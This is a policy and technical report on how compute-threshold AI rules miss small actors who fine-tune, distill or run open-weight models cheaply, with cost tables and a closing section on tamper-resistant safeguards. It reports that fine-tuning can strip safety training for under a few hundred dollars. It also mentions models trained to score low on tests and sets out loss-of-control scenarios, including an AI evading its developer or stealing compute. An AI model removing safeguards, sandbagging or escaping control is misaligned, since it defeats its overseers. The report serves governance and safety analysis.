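# Small actors, modified open-weight models and the limits of frontier-scale AI monitoring

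## What does frontier-scale monitoring look for, and who falls outside it?

Since 2023, governments have written rules for the most capable AI models, mostly using size to identify them. A typical rule applies only to models that took an exceptional amount of computation to train, or to developers with exceptional revenue. Proposals for closer oversight would also monitor the very large clusters of chips that such training needs. People in the field call the most advanced current models "frontier" models, so oversight that selects projects by large training runs, large clusters or large revenue can be called frontier-scale monitoring.

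Small actors are the startups, criminal groups and individuals who have far less computing power and money than a leading AI developer. None of them could pay to train a frontier model from nothing. Some developers, however, publish finished models that anyone may download, run and change, and a small actor can start from one of those. The worry about monitoring then runs in four steps:

1. Some AI projects may be dangerous enough that someone should stop them before they do harm (preemption).
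2. Nobody can stop a project without first finding it.
3. Current methods find projects by their size.
4. So if a small project were dangerous, the authorities would learn of it only after the harm.

The conclusion is that size-based methods would give no warning if a small project were dangerous, not that any small project is. The third step is a claim about existing law that readers can check against the rules, and it mostly holds.

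### Weights, training and open release

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine the model's output for any input. A small language model has about a billion of them, and the largest have more than a trillion. A program, rather than a developer, sets these numbers during training. It runs an example through the model, measures the error in the model's prediction, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

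Pre-training is the first and by far the largest stage of training, in which the model learns general knowledge from a vast and varied body of text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, usually with a small fraction of the original computation. Developers use it to make a model better at particular tasks and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. These trained refusals are one kind of safeguard, and filters that block harmful questions or answers are another.

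"Compute" means computing power, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in training. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^25 FLOP. Running the finished model also takes computation, called inference compute.

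Most leading companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests, so they can watch for abuse and cut off users. The developer of an open-weight model gives up both powers, because anyone can download, run and modify the weights. Nobody can recall the files once they are released, and anyone who has them can keep training the model. This includes malicious fine-tuning, which aims to remove the model's safeguards or increase its ability to do harm.

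### Why regulators chose compute as the signal

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule or monitoring duty applies. The case for using one starts with the observation that prediction errors fall smoothly as developers use more compute to train larger models on more data. Practical abilities also improve, but less predictably. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, but the skill improved sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If new abilities can appear unpredictably in the largest models, those models are the first place to look for new dangers.

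Compute is also convenient to regulate. Developers must plan a large training run and reserve the chips for it, so they know roughly how much compute they will use before they begin. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so an outsider can check the billing records afterwards. The chips are scarce, and few firms make them. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, draws on earlier work by Sastry and colleagues to argue that compute, unlike data and algorithms, is physical, so inspectors can detect it, count it and deny it to someone.

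A high compute threshold also picks out firms that can afford lawyers and safety tests, because models of that scale are expensive to develop. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost of developing GPT-4 at well over $100 million, and outside researchers estimated $70 million to $290 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* relies most heavily on this point. Critics of thresholds wanted governments to measure dangerous abilities directly. The article replies that testing every new model would mean thousands of expensive evaluations of systems that foreseeably pose no risk, and that startups would be least able to afford them. It proposes using compute to decide which models to test, then imposing restrictions only on the basis of the results. Direct tests also lack a common standard, developers can train a model to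 score low on them, and testing can begin only once the model exists.

This is a good case, but most of it concerns projects that train a model from scratch. A small actor who downloads an open-weight model gets the result of someone else's 10^25 FLOP of training without buying any of that compute. Transformer's answer to the worry about concealment also doesn't extend to people who modify downloaded models. Transformer argues that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it, which may be true, but these people haven't spent that kind of money. Transformer defends monitoring as a way to notice dangerous abilities when they first emerge, and sets aside the question of what to do once those abilities spread to smaller models.

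Supporters of thresholds concede much of this. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that methods applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, and suggests a lower threshold for open models for that reason. It also cites research in which improvements in algorithms were equivalent to doubling the compute budget about every nine months. At that rate, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 6 × 10^24 in three years, below the thresholds at which safety duties now begin in the EU (10^25) and California (10^26). Some narrow models, such as the drug-discovery tool MegaSyn, were never large. When researchers directed MegaSyn towards toxicity instead of away from it, it produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours.

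Kembery concludes more broadly that regulation rests on a "Big Compute" picture of AI, in which capable models are few, expensive and easy to see. Kembery argues that a "Proliferation" picture of small, modified and openly released models may replace it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) adds that ability increasingly comes from how people run a model, for instance by letting it reason for longer or giving it tools. Ansari compared the EU's threshold, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none attaches any duty to inference.

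### What each rule catches

The EU's AI Act covers smaller models than any of the American rules do, and its duties come in two tiers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as "general-purpose" if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. That amount of compute is typical for a model with one billion weights, so many small developers qualify. Their duties are mostly paperwork: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Safety duties begin at 10^25 FLOP, where the Act presumes "systemic risk". Developers of models above that threshold must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Developers who release a model under an open-source licence are exempt from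 some of the paperwork but from none of the safety duties.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and imposing fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024, and at that pace a fixed threshold falls a factor of ten behind the frontier in about a year and a half. The EU's threshold therefore covers more companies each year, though still only those that spend heavily on training.

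California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the law also has a revenue test, under which a "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure, as the trade publication The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, which the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits.

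| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What brings a project into scope | Main duties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Over 10^25 FLOP for safety duties; over 10^23 FLOP for documentation | Test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model, notify the Commission | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Over 10^26 operations; "large" developers also have over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Goodwin; PolicyRisk |
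| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | The Paypers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Morrison Foerster |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked by President Trump | Over 10^26 operations; over 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Report training plans, safety-test results and protective measures to the government | *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* |

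The revoked federal order was the only one of the five with a separate, much lower threshold for a dangerous specialty. It would have covered some biology models at a thousandth of the general threshold. Some proposals that have not become law go further, including a treaty that would set much lower thresholds for everyone.

California's legislators acknowledged the limits of SB 53's coverage in the law itself. Its text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

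### When someone modifies a released model

Fine-tuning is the point at which a rule could cover a small actor, so it matters how the rule counts it. The EU and California count fine-tuning differently, but a small actor escapes the main duties under both.

Under the AI Act, the duties fall on a model's "provider", roughly whoever develops it and places it on the European market under their own name, free or for payment. Any fine-tuning by the original provider counts towards that provider's total. When someone else fine-tunes the model, the Commission asks whether the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its working indicator of such a difference is using more than one third of the original training compute for the modification.

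A modifier who retrains all the weights passes the one-third mark only by using more than a third as much data as the original developer did, because training compute is proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data. For the 10^25 FLOP model described earlier, that means more than 5 trillion tokens. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original training compute, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. A modifier who passes the mark with a systemic-risk model takes on the full safety duties for the new version. The Commission's guidelines state that few current modifications would qualify, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

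The Commission made the test relative because any given modification takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would have treated large and small models unequally. But the indicator measures how much training someone did, while the legal test concerns how much the model changed. Lawyers writing for Technology's Legal Edge say they have seen institutions fine-tune open-weight models on fairly small data sets and quickly change what the models could do. EU rules leave room to address such cases. The guidelines are not binding, the one-third figure is only indicative, and the Commission may designate a model as a systemic risk even below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. However, the Commission can use this flexibility only if somebody has noticed the model.

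A model kept in-house can still be in scope. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming otherwise, and the Commission's guidelines count some internal uses, such as those that affect the rights of people in the EU. But this matters only for a modifier that qualifies as a provider, and a small one will not.

Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's 10^26 figure includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. On its face, then, a copy of an open-weight model that already exceeds the threshold is still a frontier model after even the lightest fine-tuning. However capable its model, a small actor is not a "large frontier developer" because it falls below the revenue threshold. New York's $500 million test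 also excludes small actors, regardless of how fine-tuning is treated.

SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a fixed threshold instead. It would have treated a covered model as a new model if it was fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, and as a derivative of the original otherwise. For a model that took 10^26 operations to train, that threshold is 30% of the original compute, close to the EU's one third. Only a wealthy modifier could afford that much fine-tuning under either rule.

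### Three actors and two dangers

How much this matters depends on who the small actor is and what might go wrong. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses an AI to cause. Loss of control is when an AI system pursues goals its operators did not choose and they cannot stop it. SB 53 covers both. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons and a model evading the control of its developer or user.

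Misuse and loss of control probably relate to the frontier in different ways. Someone who wants to misuse AI needs a model good enough for a particular crime, and that threshold stays roughly fixed while open-weight models improve. Once a downloadable model reaches it, the size of the newest training run hardly matters. An AI that escapes control has to get past people trying to stop it, who may have better AI of their own. That could require ability close to the best available, in which case monitoring the frontier remains a sensible way to anticipate the danger. If much less capable systems can escape control, the case for frontier-scale monitoring is weaker for both dangers.

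A startup is the easiest small actor to find because it has a registered name, investors and a cloud account, and it wants customers. It would probably obey a rule that applied to it. Legislators have left startups out on purpose and could include them by lowering a threshold, but that would burden many harmless firms. Startups seldom intend harm, so misuse would come mainly through their customers, or through strangers who download a modified model that a startup has published. Loss of control is a worry more specific to startups, because of the three actors they have the most engineering skill and the strongest commercial reason to build systems that act on their own. They may also have little money for testing those systems.

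Lowering the threshold does little by itself to detect criminal groups, because these rules rely on developers to report themselves and criminals will not. A cloud company, a website that hosts models, a victim or the police would have to notice them instead. Such a group exists to misuse its tools. It has some interest in keeping them obedient, since a tool that ignores instructions earns nothing, but much less interest in containing the damage if one escapes its control.

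Individuals have the least money and are by far the most numerous. Someone working alone has no colleagues who might talk and may need no supplier beyond a download site. For misuse, the main question is whether a model can supply the expertise that one person lacks. The profit motive restrains most criminals, but not the rare individual who wants mass casualties. An individual could also cause a loss of control, either through carelessness or by deliberately setting an AI loose. Deliberate release is both misuse and loss of control, because the person intends the release but nobody chooses what the system does next.

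## How much compute does it take to modify and run a released model?

The developer of an open-weight model has already paid for the compute to train it, so users pay only to modify and run it. Almost anyone can afford to modify one. The cost of running one varies much more, from the price of a gaming computer for a small model to hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for a single copy of the best model.

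### What further training costs

Researchers usually write the rule of thumb for training compute, six operations per weight per token, as

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights in use and D is the number of tokens. Two of the six operations come from running the model forward to make a prediction, since each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The other four come from working backwards through the model to find out how much each weight contributed to the error.

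N counts only the weights in use because many large models are "mixtures of experts", which divide most of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each token. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has about 2.78 trillion weights but uses only about 103 billion of them per token, according to the chip maker AMD (2026). Running it takes enough memory for all the weights, but only enough arithmetic for the ones in use.

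Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 30 billion active weights on 100 million tokens, about as much text as a thousand books. The job takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^8, or 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at peak, and real training runs often achieve around 40% of that. One H100 would finish in 45,000 seconds, or twelve and a half hours. In mid-October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The computing time would cost $34 at the first price and $44 at the second.

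At the same rental price, the original training would have cost about $4 million, some 120,000 times as much as the fine-tuning. According to an August 2025 analysis in *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, developers were training recent open-weight models on 20 times as much data per active weight as the 2022 "Chinchilla" study had found optimal. That optimum is roughly 20 tokens per weight, so a model with 30 billion active weights would have been trained on about 12 trillion tokens, which takes 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers train smaller models for this long partly because they are cheaper to run, and anyone who downloads one gets the same saving.

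The $34 covers computing time only. Data, skilled staff and failed attempts cost extra, although ten failures would still leave the computing bill below $400. Training also needs several times as much memory as running a model, because the program stores a correction and some running averages for every weight it changes. Someone modifying a model would probably spread the work over several chips, which would shorten the wait but barely change the total chip-hours. Memory is a bigger obstacle with the largest models. The formula gives only 43 chip-hours for fine-tuning Kimi K3 on 100 million tokens, but retraining all of its weights would require renting hundreds of H100s at once just to have enough memory. Methods that freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones need much less memory.

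At the transaction price of $2.74 an hour, $1 million buys about 365,000 hours on an H100, or 5 × 10^23 FLOP. It buys 4 × 10^23 FLOP at the advertised price and 7 × 10^23 at $2 an hour, which is below both prices. All three totals are between 14 and 25 times too small to reach the EU's threshold for safety duties. At $2.74 an hour, spending the whole $1 million to modify the 30-billion-weight model above would also fall just short of the EU's one-third test for modifications. Finding out how dangerous a model could become for that money would take experiments.

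The following table applies the same assumptions (H100s at 40% of peak speed and $2.74 an hour) to a range of training runs.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | H100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune 30 billion active weights on 100 million tokens | 1.8 × 10^19 | 12.5 | $34 |
| Fine-tune Kimi K3 on 100 million tokens | 6.2 × 10^19 | 43 | $120 |
| Largest run for $1 million | 5.3 × 10^23 | 365,000 | $1 million |
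| Modification that passes the EU's one-third test for a 10^25 FLOP model | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 million | $6.3 million |
| EU threshold for safety duties | 10^25 | 6.9 million | $19 million |
| California threshold | 10^26 | 69 million | $190 million |

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose a stricter rule for fine-tuning than the EU's. They would add fine-tuning compute to a model's total once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They base the 15% on how much extra training it takes to improve a model measurably. In the Chinchilla data, a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. The error also varies randomly by about 1%, so an improvement has to reach about 2% before anyone can be confident that it is real. A 2% improvement takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times the original compute, an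 increase of 14.4%.

Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, far too many for a regulator to follow. Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal leaves small actors out on purpose. They estimate that crossing their 15% line for a 10^26 FLOP model would cost over $15 million.

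Pistillo and Villalobos's derivation also treats fine-tuning as additional general-purpose training. That assumption fits a company trying to disguise the training of a new all-purpose model, but a criminal may want only one narrow skill, which can improve with much less compute. They cite Minerva, a model that Google fine-tuned for mathematics with less than 10% of the original compute, and a technique that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1%.

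### Distillation and reuse

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student's training compute can be small because much of the computation was already done in training the teacher. The teacher can even be a closed model, since distillation requires its outputs but not its weights. A team of six built Orca, a model with 13 billion weights, by training on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Orca took about a tenth of ChatGPT's training compute. Another student, MiniMA, took a fiftieth of the compute used to train its teacher, a Llama model.

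From examples like these, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by up to about tenfold. This estimate is rough because they infer it partly from how much smaller student models are than their teachers, and a student doesn't always match its teacher's performance. In the one direct comparison they plot, distilled models reached the same performance as ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

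A more recent case shows how distillation can improve a model that anyone can download. Epoch AI lists scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Qwen2.5 32B, an open-weight model from September 2024, scored 47%. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a version of Qwen2.5 32B on the outputs of R1, DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model, and in January 2025 that version scored 62%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a closed model, had reached the same score only four months earlier. Distillation raised the Qwen model's score by 15 points without changing the model's size, though it may help less on tasks unlike these science questions.

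Developers can also reuse a model more directly. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards, a new agent can start by imitating one that has already learned the task. In experiments with this method, called kickstarting, the new agent matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps and went on to beat it by 42%. A related method, reincarnation, gave a 10- to 15-fold saving when the goal was to match the earlier agent and a two- to fivefold saving when the goal was to surpass it. Model expansion, which adds untrained weights to a trained model and then trains the larger whole, has saved between 20% and 76% of the compute in various experiments, or about fourfold at most. Most of the experiments used models that were tiny by current standards, and Pistillo and Villalobos note that the researchers did not design them to measure savings. Multiplying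 the factors together would therefore give a large but poorly supported estimate.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good example of large-scale reuse among current open-weight models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with a much larger budget for post-training, mainly reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic command-line tasks, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5. This shows that K3 had a good deal of ability left to draw out after its developer had first finished with it, though not that a small actor could do the same, since Moonshot is well funded. Others can now start from the improved version, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available to download.

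To close the distillation gap, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators either cover any student model whose teacher exceeds the threshold or lower the threshold tenfold for student models. Either rule would work on companies that report how they trained their models, but a small actor who trains a model in private would have no reason to report it.

### Spending more compute on each answer

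A model's ability also depends on how much compute its user uses for each task. The training total does not include this compute. The simplest way to use more compute is to generate many answers and keep the best one. Reasoning models instead write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

A model with the Chinchilla balance is trained on 20 tokens per weight, so its training compute is 120N² FLOP, where N is the number of weights. A training run of 10^24 FLOP therefore implies about 90 billion weights. Producing a token normally takes about two operations per weight, or roughly 2 × 10^11 FLOP for a model of this size. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that spending 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of compute on a request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Most abilities stop improving beyond that point, but in mathematics and programming, 100,000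 to a million times as much inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives the rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in pre-training compute. By that rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP. The model's actual training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold, but the equivalent training compute is about six times California's. Ord's rule agrees with the estimate by Pistillo and Villalobos, but this is weak confirmation because both draw on the same 2023 study.

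The trade has limits. Ord points out that many techniques reach a plateau, and that a model from the time of GPT-4 probably could not use 100,000 times its normal compute productively. Researchers have to develop ways to raise the plateau, and they have been doing so quickly. OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. The gains are largest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. Someone looking for a flaw in software can often generate a thousand attempts and test them all automatically, which isn't possible for someone who wants help with a laboratory experiment.

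Ord concludes that if ability comes increasingly from inference, open weights alone become less useful and less dangerous, because whoever downloads a model still has to pay for most of its ability. This is true, but the cost can be small relative to the value of the result. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, which a profitable criminal group can easily afford.

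The conclusion also depends on whether the developer or the user runs the inference. Ord describes a second possibility, in which developers use inference compute during training and build the result into the weights. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind built in 2017, worked this way. Its model guessed good moves, and a search procedure used thousands of those guesses to look ahead and find better ones. DeepMind had two copies of the combined system play 25,000 games, then trained the model to predict the moves that the search had found, so that it could make better guesses without searching. The improved model guided the next round of search, and the process repeated. When a developer does something similar with a language model and releases the weights, users also benefit from that inference compute. The heavy reinforcement learning behind Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that at least some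 open-weight developers now do this.

Regulators would find it hard to count inference compute toward a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos propose adding the training equivalent of any unusually heavy inference to a model's compute total. Ord objects that such a threshold would depend on how somebody uses a model, not only on the model itself. The same downloaded file could be below the threshold on one person's computer and above it on another's.

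### Better algorithms

The compute needed for a given ability also falls every year as researchers find better training methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review from February 2026, collects three estimates of the rate. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which means the compute needed halves every six months. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a threefold improvement a year, or a halving every seven and a half months.

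The three estimates are close, though they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues started from the prices of open models and removed the effect of falling hardware costs, Epoch AI measured training compute, and Amodei made an informed guess. Their agreement supports a figure of about threefold a year, but not a precise one.

At these rates, in two to three years $1 million would buy a model as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP today, if chips cost the same to rent. Chips might well become more expensive. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A small actor may also have to wait for improvements that leading developers keep secret. But small actors who modify released models don't need to discover these improvements or train a model from scratch, because the next open-weight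 model will include them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that rules tied only to training compute will need continual adjustment, and eventually tests of what models can do. Lowering a threshold every year would keep up with better algorithms, but it would not help with modification. The fine-tuning run in the first row of the table uses less than 1/500,000 of the compute needed to reach the EU's safety threshold, and better algorithms will make such runs even smaller.

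### The hardware for one copy

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory attached to the chips. In a mixture-of-experts model, this means all of the weights. AMD explains that Kimi K3 selects only 16 of its 896 main experts for each token, but every expert has to stay loaded because the next token may need different ones.

Developers often store a large model's weights at about four bits each, instead of the usual 16, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. A trillion weights at four bits take up about 500 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so sixteen of them (1,280 GB) can hold two copies of such a model, with some memory left for running them. Kimi K2.6, a trillion-weight model that Moonshot released in April 2026, takes up about 520 GB at four bits and needs at least eight H100s per copy, according to Local AI Master, a guide for people who run models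 on their own hardware. Eight H100s rent for about $22 an hour, or $190,000 a year.

The best open-weight models no longer fit on that hardware. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 TB, three times as much. AMD ran the model on eight of its newest chips, which have 288 GB each, and estimated that the weights and one million-token conversation would fill 71% of the memory. AMD checked only that the model gave correct answers, not how fast it ran. The cloud company Spheron says the smallest documented setup on older hardware is 32 H100s. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same number of weights, so its requirements should be similar.

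Renting 32 H100s costs about $88 an hour. Eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips can also hold Kimi K3, and they cost about $87 an hour at the $10.85 per chip-hour reported in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Either way, running one copy for a year costs about $760,000, which few individuals but many startups could pay. A group with a specific job might need the model for only a week, which would cost about $15,000.

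Someone content with the unmodified model doesn't need to rent chips. Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026). An hour on a private cluster costs $87, which would buy 8.7 million tokens of output from Moonshot. To match Moonshot's price per token, the cluster would have to produce about 2,400 tokens per second, and one person is unlikely to need that many. But Moonshot can see its customers' requests, and customers can't change the weights. A small actor who wants a modified model or privacy has to pay for idle hardware or find a hosting company that will run the modified weights.

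### When does frontier ability reach a single consumer chip?

Smaller models avoid most of these costs. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one high-end gaming chip, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from six to twelve months earlier. One such model, EXAONE 4.0 32B from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in practical work may be somewhat longer.

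Later evidence is thinner. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, has 32 GB of memory. CodeSOTA's *Local AI model fit for RTX 5090 32GB* estimated in October 2026 that it can hold a model with 35 billion weights at six bits each, taking up 26.3 GB. Kimi K3's weights would fill the memory of about fifty such cards. A gaming card can therefore run a model with a larger model's ability only if developers build a much smaller model with the same ability.

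AI Engineer's *The Desktop Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2026 talk in which Ahmad Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, one of the large open-weight models of 2026, by late 2027. That is about 18 months after the talk. Osman calls this conservative, but it implies a slower pace than Epoch AI measured in 2025. The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in May 2026. Adding 18 months gives a lag of nearly two years between the frontier and a gaming chip, compared with Epoch AI's six to twelve months. Epoch AI's figure deserves more weight because it comes from measured scores, while Osman's is a forecast. But Epoch AI's figure is more than a year old, and the largest models have grown a great deal since.

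A lag of a year or two behind the frontier makes little difference for some kinds of misuse. Someone running a model on a gaming chip doesn't need a cloud account, so neither a compute threshold nor a cloud provider's records would reveal who they are.

### Why many copies remain expensive

A "copy" of a model can mean a set of weights in memory or a separate conversation. One set of weights can serve many conversations at once, but each conversation needs some memory of its own. By AMD's estimates for Kimi K3, a conversation of a million tokens takes up about 14 GB on each of the eight chips, which leaves room for perhaps five more like it. Short conversations take up much less, and AMD set up its test to allow up to 64 at once.

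Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3 as a commercial service, according to the cloud company Northflank. Renting 64 B300s at the current price would cost almost $700 an hour, or about $6 million a year.

Moonshot's prices give another estimate. An AI agent that writes 50 tokens a second continuously produces 4.3 million tokens a day, which cost $43 at $10 per million. A thousand such agents would cost $43,000 a day, or about $16 million a year, excluding the charge for the text they read. Moonshot keeps its chips busy by serving many customers at once, so a small actor would struggle to run the same agents for much less.

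A small actor can have nearly the same model as a leading developer but can run far fewer copies of it. Ord cites an estimate by Amodei that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. If heavy reasoning uses a hundred times more inference compute per task, both actors can run only a hundredth as many tasks at once, so the ratio between them stays the same.

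Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Another drop of that size would cut the cost of running the thousand agents to about $1.6 million a year, but competing agents would become cheaper too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, and most of the new chips go to large companies.

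The cost of running copies matters less for misuse than for loss of control. A criminal who needs one good answer or one working attack can manage with a single copy for a few days. An AI system trying to overpower its opponents through numbers would need thousands of copies or more, and either someone would have to pay for the chips or the system would have to steal access to them.

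## Can a developer build safeguards that survive fine-tuning?

Almost anyone can afford to fine-tune a released model, so it matters a great deal whether its safeguards survive. Researchers call this tamper resistance and usually measure it by how much training an attacker needs to undo a safeguard. They often count that training in steps, each a single adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. Developers have made progress on this measure since 2023, but in published tests, which used models with eight billion weights or fewer, undoing even the strongest safeguards took less than $100 of computing time.

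### Why the attacker has the advantage

After releasing an open-weight model, a developer can no longer monitor its users or fix its weaknesses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone who runs the model can easily disable a filter that comes with it. That leaves only the safeguards inside the weights, which the developer has to finish building before release.

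An attacker who fine-tunes the model chooses the data, the method and the length of the training, and can start again from a fresh copy if an attempt fails. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) explains that however long the developer spends on a safeguard, the attacker can respond with a larger budget. Security researchers make a similar point about testing defences, noting that most realistic attackers who can run 100 rounds of an attack can also run 1,000.

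The first results, in 2023, were discouraging. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples could undo a model's safety training, and that even fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken it. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, including the largest, with 70 billion weights, for less than $200. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation, taken from earlier work, which is that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. Instead, it adds a thin "wrapper" that alters the model's behaviour and that a little more training can remove.

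### Two strategies and four templates

Researchers have since proposed many ways to build safeguards that last. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen, twelve of them from 2025 or later. An attacker wants a model that gives harmful help and still works well, so a developer can try to prevent either outcome. Twelve of the fifteen defences aim to make harmful training ineffective, and the other three aim to make it ruin the model. Zloczower and colleagues call the first approach anchoring and the second self-destruction.

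Training reduces an error that researchers call a "loss". Ordinary safety training adjusts the model's weights, θ, to minimise a loss L_align(θ) with two parts, one for failing to refuse harmful requests and one for answering ordinary requests badly. The fifteen defences modify this loss according to four templates.

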